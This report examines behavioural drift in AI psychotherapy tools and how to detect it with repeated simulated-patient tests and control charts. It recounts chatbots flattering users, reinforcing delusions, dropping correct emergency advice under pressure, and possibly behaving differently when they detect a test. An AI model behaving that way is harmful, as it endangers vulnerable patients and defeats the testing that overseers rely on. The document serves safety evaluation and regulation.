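An AI psychotherapy tool may start to treat patients differently even if its maker freezes the foundation model, tests every update and reports the significant ones. This is behavioural drift, a change in how a tool responds that its maker did not decide on or declare. As with an unreported update, patients no longer get the behaviour the trial measured, but with drift nobody knows there is a change to report.

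### Drift, updates and chance

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged tool can answer the same message differently each time, but its overall pattern of replies should stay the same. Suppose a tool asks about suicidal thoughts in 95 of 100 conversations where it should, both in March and in June. It hasn't drifted, even if the five failures involve different patients each time. If the figure falls to 80 in June and the maker has released nothing since March, the tool has drifted. If the maker released an update in May, the fall is a side effect of that update, and the rules on significant changes apply.

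*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a measure of such changes. Testers send the same requests to two versions of a system and count how often the type of outcome differs, for example because one version answers and the other hands the user to a human. But if a tool hands over a borderline message 95 per cent of the time, at random, the outcomes will differ in 9.5 per cent of repeated pairs (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) even when the version is the same. The measure also misses changes in what an answer contains, such as a tool beginning to flatter its patients, because the type of outcome is still an answer.

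*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) accounts for chance by first comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, and a later difference counts as drift only if it is clearly larger. The paper cites earlier research in which unchanged models contradicted themselves in 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of cases.

Ordinary software monitoring is little help, because a tool whose behaviour drifts produces no error messages. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists three causes of this drift: an update by the supplier, a shift in what users write, and worse output as the text the model processes gets longer. In therapy tools that remember their patients, that memory is a fourth cause.

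### Unannounced changes by the supplier

The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter its users. OpenAI did not intend this, and it did not announce the update in advance because it expected its effects to be subtle. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about a day.

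OpenAI missed the problem because none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and please them. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The update also combined the training signal from users' ratings with several other changes, including better use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The maker of a therapy tool could make the same mistake by testing a new model, a new memory feature and a reworded instruction only separately.

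OpenAI noticed within three days, but it had 500 million weekly users who could complain, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An average mental health DiGA has about 1,200 patients at a time, and many of them might welcome a more agreeable therapist rather than complain.

Researchers have since found a large change in a model's behaviour while its name stayed the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to play users with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, in conversations of 20 messages, each with a reply. It compared results from October 2025 with those of an earlier test in August, using the same 14 opening messages. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results stayed roughly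 the same, so a difference in the testing is less likely to have caused the reversal.

This change was an improvement, but a maker relying on that name would have had no warning of either an improvement or a decline. The name was an alias, which the supplier can point to a newer version at any time. Pinning a specific version avoids this risk, provided that the supplier does not change that version.

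Some hosting companies apparently change the models they serve without announcing it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 model services from ten providers. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to its possible first words, which shift when almost anything in the model changes. They found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI and 34 in models that their developers publish for download. A toolmaker that rents such a model from a hosting company therefore doesn't get the stability of running its own copy. At the average rate of 0.86 changes a year per service, a tool would go through one or two during a 20-month provisional listing. No provider confirmed a change, and some of the suspected changes may have had no effect a patient would notice.

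Even an unchanged model can give worse replies if the computers running it are faulty. InfoQ (2025) reports that three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently lowered the quality of its Claude models in August and early September 2025. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). The company's evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which recommends that companies test supplier updates as they would any other software component, mentions routing errors that affected up to 16 per cent of requests.

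In spring 2026 Anthropic had a similar problem with its programming tool Claude Code, this time because of its own changes. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The company began investigating in early March but at first struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation, and it reversed the last of the changes on 20 April. A depressed patient has much less evidence of a decline than a programmer, who can usually tell when code stops working.

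### Long conversations

A tool can also get worse during a single conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long interactions because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

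*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how soon chatbots cross a boundary, for instance by promising that nothing bad will happen, taking on the role of a therapist or endorsing a harmful belief. Fifty virtual patients each talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 for up to 20 turns, and a conversation ended as soon as the chatbot crossed a boundary. When the patients followed a fixed script, the chatbot did so in 87 per cent of conversations, after 9.2 turns on average. When the patients adapted to the chatbot's replies and pressed on its weak points, the share was 88 per cent, but the average fell to 4.6 turns.

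A safety test of three or four turns would have missed most of the chatbots' failures with scripted patients. The failure rates sound worse than they are because about half of the breaches were assurances such as "you will definitely be fine", which can feed a panic patient's need for reassurance but are far less dangerous than encouraging self-harm. GPT-5.2 both played the patients and judged the replies, though the researchers checked a sample by hand. The chatbots also failed more often in Chinese than in English, so a German listing should depend on tests in German.

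The largest of these studies, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), simulated 30 users by combining five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. Nine chatbots each talked to every simulated user three times, for up to ten turns, for a total of 810 conversations. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply with users who had signs of mania or psychosis. Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, with Grok as the exception.

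In both studies the simulated patients also became more demanding as the conversations went on, so the results don't separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of pressure. A maker could separate them by inserting the same worrying message at turn 2 in some conversations and at turn 40 in others.

Pressure from a user can be enough on its own to change a chatbot's advice. In *SIM-UT* (2026), simulated users described symptoms to medical triage chatbots. In one exchange, the chatbot correctly told the user to seek emergency care, then withdrew the advice when the user played down the symptom without adding new information. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that models become less likely to stick to a correct answer when a user keeps raising alternatives. Depressed patients often play down how bad things are, and human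 therapists learn not to accept the first "I'm fine, really".

OpenAI has since said, according to The Decoder, that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95 per cent reliable in longer, difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 per cent. The company doesn't give the starting level, so this could mean a rise from 60 to 90 per cent or from 40 to 60.

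A checking layer like Limbic's may improve more than the replies it corrects. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, its later replies were also less concerning, and the difference was still detectable five turns later.

### Memory and personalisation

Short sessions limit the problem only if each one starts afresh, but a therapy tool has to keep information about its patients between sessions. Suppose a man with social anxiety says in week 1 that he hates being pushed. The tool saves a note that he prefers a gentle approach and adds similar notes after later sessions. By week 6 it no longer suggests that he phone a friend, although facing feared situations is central to CBT for anxiety. His treatment has changed without any change to the model or its instructions.

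The evidence on memory is thin and mixed. OpenAI found cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but no evidence that it does so broadly. Memory can also make a tool safer. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced short notes on earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In tests where the risk became clear only across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes, which a therapy tool could carry from session to session.

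Most chatbot tests leave out memory. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats so that one conversation wouldn't influence the next, and Weilnhammer and colleagues tested models without the memory that consumer products add. A maker would need simulated patients with seven weeks of stored notes to test a tool as a patient experiences it in week 8.

### New users and new uses

A tool's safety record can also get worse because different people start using it. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the most concerning behaviour with simulated psychosis and mania, and the least with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Suppose a tool for depression handles 98 per cent of conversations safely with depressed patients, but only 80 per cent with people who have psychosis. If the second group grows from 1 to 5 per cent of users, unsafe conversations rise by a third, from 218 to 290 in every 10,000. A telemedicine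 platform with a lax questionnaire could cause this shift without the maker knowing.

People may also start using the same tool for new purposes. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Patients might similarly start asking a CBT tool about their medication or their divorce. The FDA's advisory committee thought it important to keep a product's function from drifting from its intended use, and suggested automatic reminders of what the tool is for. Such reminders would do more to keep conversations on topic than to prevent wrong prescriptions.

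### Duties when nobody decided on a change

The DiGA rules require the maker to report significant changes, which seems to depend on the maker knowing about them. Device law and the AI Act go somewhat further by requiring makers to look for problems.

| Source of drift | Duty most likely to apply | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced change by the supplier | DiGA notice once the maker knows and the effect is significant; possibly a new assessment under the AI Act | The maker, if it tests regularly |
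| Worsening in long conversations | Incident report if someone may have come to serious harm | Somebody who reads whole conversations |
| Memory | Incident report, as above | Perhaps a therapist who also sees the patient |
| New users or uses | Search for systematic misuse under the MDR | Insurers, from diagnoses; prescribers |

The MDR requires makers to collect and analyse experience with each device throughout its life. Their clinical follow-up must also aim to identify systematic misuse, which makes it well suited to detecting a shift in users. But the MDR doesn't prescribe how often a maker must test a chatbot. A class IIa maker has to update its periodic safety report at least every two years, and a class IIb maker every year. A problem as brief as the GPT-4o episode could start and end many times between reports.

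Under the AI Act, a supplier's unannounced update that affects compliance could count as a substantial modification, because the maker hadn't foreseen it. The device would then need a new conformity assessment, but the maker might not learn of the update until months later, if at all. From August 2028, the Act is also expected to require makers of high-risk devices to monitor performance systematically, which is more useful in practice.

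If a tool's behaviour worsens in long conversations, there is no duty to report a change, because the tool has behaved this way from the start. The entry tests should have found this fault. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) argues that a significant shift in a product's behaviour may require reassessment or even notification to the regulator, although the product's own code hasn't changed.

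American law leaves similar gaps. It requires reports of malfunctions and, in the TEMPO pilot, of new risks, but these duties help only with problems that somebody has noticed. Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025), a law firm's account of the FDA committee's meeting, lists unresolved questions, including what makers must report when a device doesn't function as intended. It also describes the committee's concern that companies might use FDA approval to shield themselves from lawsuits while their products change in ways the agency never reviewed.

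### A fixed set of simulated patients

The most practical way to detect undeclared changes in a tool's behaviour is to repeat the same test on a schedule. A tester writes several hundred patient profiles and has a language model play each patient in a full conversation with the tool. A second model rates the tool's replies, and clinicians check a sample of the ratings. Before relying on the test, the tester should run it twice on the unchanged tool to measure how much the results vary by chance.

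Kaplan also suggests checking the test by causing drift of a known size on purpose. Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, varying the harmful share from none to all, to see how much harmful advice it took for the test to register a change. A therapy tool's maker could do something simpler, such as removing the instruction to ask about suicide from a test copy, and would know the test was too weak if the score hardly changed.

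Suppose the tool normally responds safely in 98 per cent of the simulated conversations, and the maker wants to notice a fall to 95 per cent. The formula used earlier for serious events gives the number of conversations needed in each of two runs, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the 5 per cent significance level:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.03² ≈ 585

The tool would fail in about 12 of the 585 conversations in the first run and about 29 in the second. With only 100 conversations per run, the expected numbers of failures are 2 and 5, and the test would detect the decline in performance only about one time in five.

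| Fall in safe responses | Conversations in each run |
|---|---|
| From 98 to 90 per cent | about 135 |
| From 98 to 95 per cent | about 585 |
| From 98 to 97 per cent | about 3,800 |

The conversations should come from many different patients. Kaplan asks each question in six wordings but counts the six answers as one unit, because they tend to agree. In the same way, a maker that ran 20 patients 29 times each would learn mostly about those 20. Using the same patients in both runs reduces the number needed, because the tester can compare each patient's results directly. If every patient whose result changed got a worse one, about 260 patients would be enough. Random variation between replies cancels much of this reduction.

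Monthly testing can also produce false alarms. If the maker compares each new run with the first at the usual significance level, it will see at least one false fall in roughly one year out of four. Factories have long used control charts to deal with this problem, plotting each result against limits calculated from normal variation. If earlier runs have firmly established the rate of 98 per cent, 585 conversations will produce about 12 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4. The conventional limit is three standard deviations above the average, so 22 failures would trigger the alarm. This would happen by chance about once in 20 years of monthly runs, whereas a real fall to 95 per cent would trigger the alarm in the first month more than nine times out of ten.

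A slow decline can stay below this limit for some time. After a fall to 97 per cent, the tool would fail in about 18 conversations a month, and the alarm would take about six months on average to go off. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the small monthly excesses and would typically detect the fall about two months sooner.

Monthly runs can also miss a fault that lasts a week. The hourly check that Chauvin and colleagues developed would help, and it costs about 14 US cents a year per model. It can't show whether a change matters to patients, but the maker can use it to decide when to start a full run. It works only with suppliers that disclose word probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23 per cent of the services they could reach on a large marketplace did so.

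Everyone involved should agree in advance on what to do after an alarm. The maker might repeat the run within two days and, if the second run also exceeds the limit, stop accepting new patients while clinicians read the failed conversations. Two false alarms in a row would be extremely unlikely, while a real fall to 95 per cent would push both runs over the limit about 86 per cent of the time. Current patients could continue with scripted exercises or a human therapist, since an abrupt stop could also harm them.

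An overall score alone is not a safe threshold. Kaplan found that it would not have revealed the drift in the altered models, because the drift was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour. A therapy tool could become better at setting homework and worse at recognising delusions while its overall score stayed at 98 per cent. Testing six kinds of harm separately, with the same chance of detecting a fall in each, would take about 3,500 conversations per run. A reply that encourages suicide should lead to suspension whatever the overall score.

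### What the tests can miss

Simulated patients can be unconvincing. Clinical experts behind *MindEval* (2025), a benchmark for mental health support, found that language models often played caricatures, such as a traumatised 60-year-old lawyer who sounded excessively ominous. Newer simulations seem better. Twenty-seven clinicians rated the conversations of Weilnhammer and colleagues 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average, and called only 1 per cent clearly artificial. *SimAI* (2026) built simulated patients from maps of how thoughts, feelings and behaviour reinforce each other. The 30 mental health professionals and trainees who interviewed them rated them more authentic than the alternatives.

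Realism matters less for detecting drift than for estimating risk. A caricature of a patient that reliably provokes a certain fault will still show whether the fault has become more common. But if real patients express despair in ways that no simulated patient does, the tool can get worse with them while its score stays the same. A fixed set of simulated patients also can't reveal a change in who uses the tool. *RADE* therefore recommends testing each update on a fresh set as well as the permanent one. With patients' consent, a maker could base the fresh profiles on problems they have recently brought to the tool.

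Testing the wrong version of the product can be just as misleading. When Kirgis and colleagues used GPT-4o through ChatGPT, it referred users to outside help 40 times as often as it did through the developer interface (API), although OpenAI presents the two as equivalent. Testers should therefore use the tool exactly as patients do. The *SIM-UT* team, for example, had simulated users message the chatbots' ordinary WhatsApp numbers.

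Some drift appears only under certain settings. One of Kaplan's models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers seemed unaffected even when three-quarters of its medical training data were harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A maker that shortens the reasoning to speed up replies on the telephone could expose a fault that earlier tests hadn't shown. Kaplan's models were small and deliberately altered, but testing a tool with reasoning on and off takes little effort.

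Makers can also tune their tools to a test they know. If a company sees the same 585 patient profiles every month, it can adjust the instructions until the tool handles all of them well, without making it any safer for other people. An independent tester could keep the profiles secret and replace a fifth of them each year. Secrecy doesn't help if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Weilnhammer and colleagues saw no sign of this, but Kaplan could not rule it out.

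The automated raters may drift too. Kaplan points out that an error that stays the same largely cancels out when testers compare two runs, so an imperfect rater can still detect change. This no longer works if the rater's supplier updates it between runs. The tester can instead run a downloaded model that nobody else can alter, and have it rate a few hundred old transcripts again before each run. If the scores change, the rater has changed. Human raters are imperfect too. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at only 0.41 with each other, and at 0.49 with the automated rater's.

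### Could payment depend on the tests?

No payer appears to have required scheduled drift tests for continued payment, or to have formally proposed doing so. The closest proposal is the FDA's idea that makers of generative devices repeat their benchmarks at intervals, but that would apply to permission to sell a device, not to payment.

The cost would be manageable. Twelve monthly runs of 585 conversations come to about 7,000 conversations a year. If each conversation costs one euro, and clinicians paid 60 euros an hour spend 20 hours checking each run, the total is about 21,000 euros. That is about 2 per cent of the roughly 1.1 million euros an average mental health DiGA brings in each year at the average negotiated price. The maker of a provisionally listed tool with few patients would find the tests harder to afford, although the tool may need them more.

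In the United States, private insurers could write such tests into their contracts, and CMS could add them to the conditions for joining ACCESS. Germany would probably need to change its rules, because the results-based part of a DiGA's price is meant to reflect how patients fare, which a score from simulated patients doesn't measure. But BfArM already has free access to each app it assesses, so a testing centre working on its behalf could hold the conversations without relying on the maker.

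Makers could reasonably object that a faulty test might cut off a small company's income. Requiring a second run before any suspension would largely address this, and insurers could withhold payments during the investigation and release them if the clinicians found nothing wrong. Even if a maker can't control its supplier, it chose that supplier and can negotiate for a fixed version or run its own copy, which patients can't do.

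Whoever runs the tests should have to report a confirmed failure to the authority responsible for the device as well as to the insurers, because stopping payment would not take a failing tool off the market.
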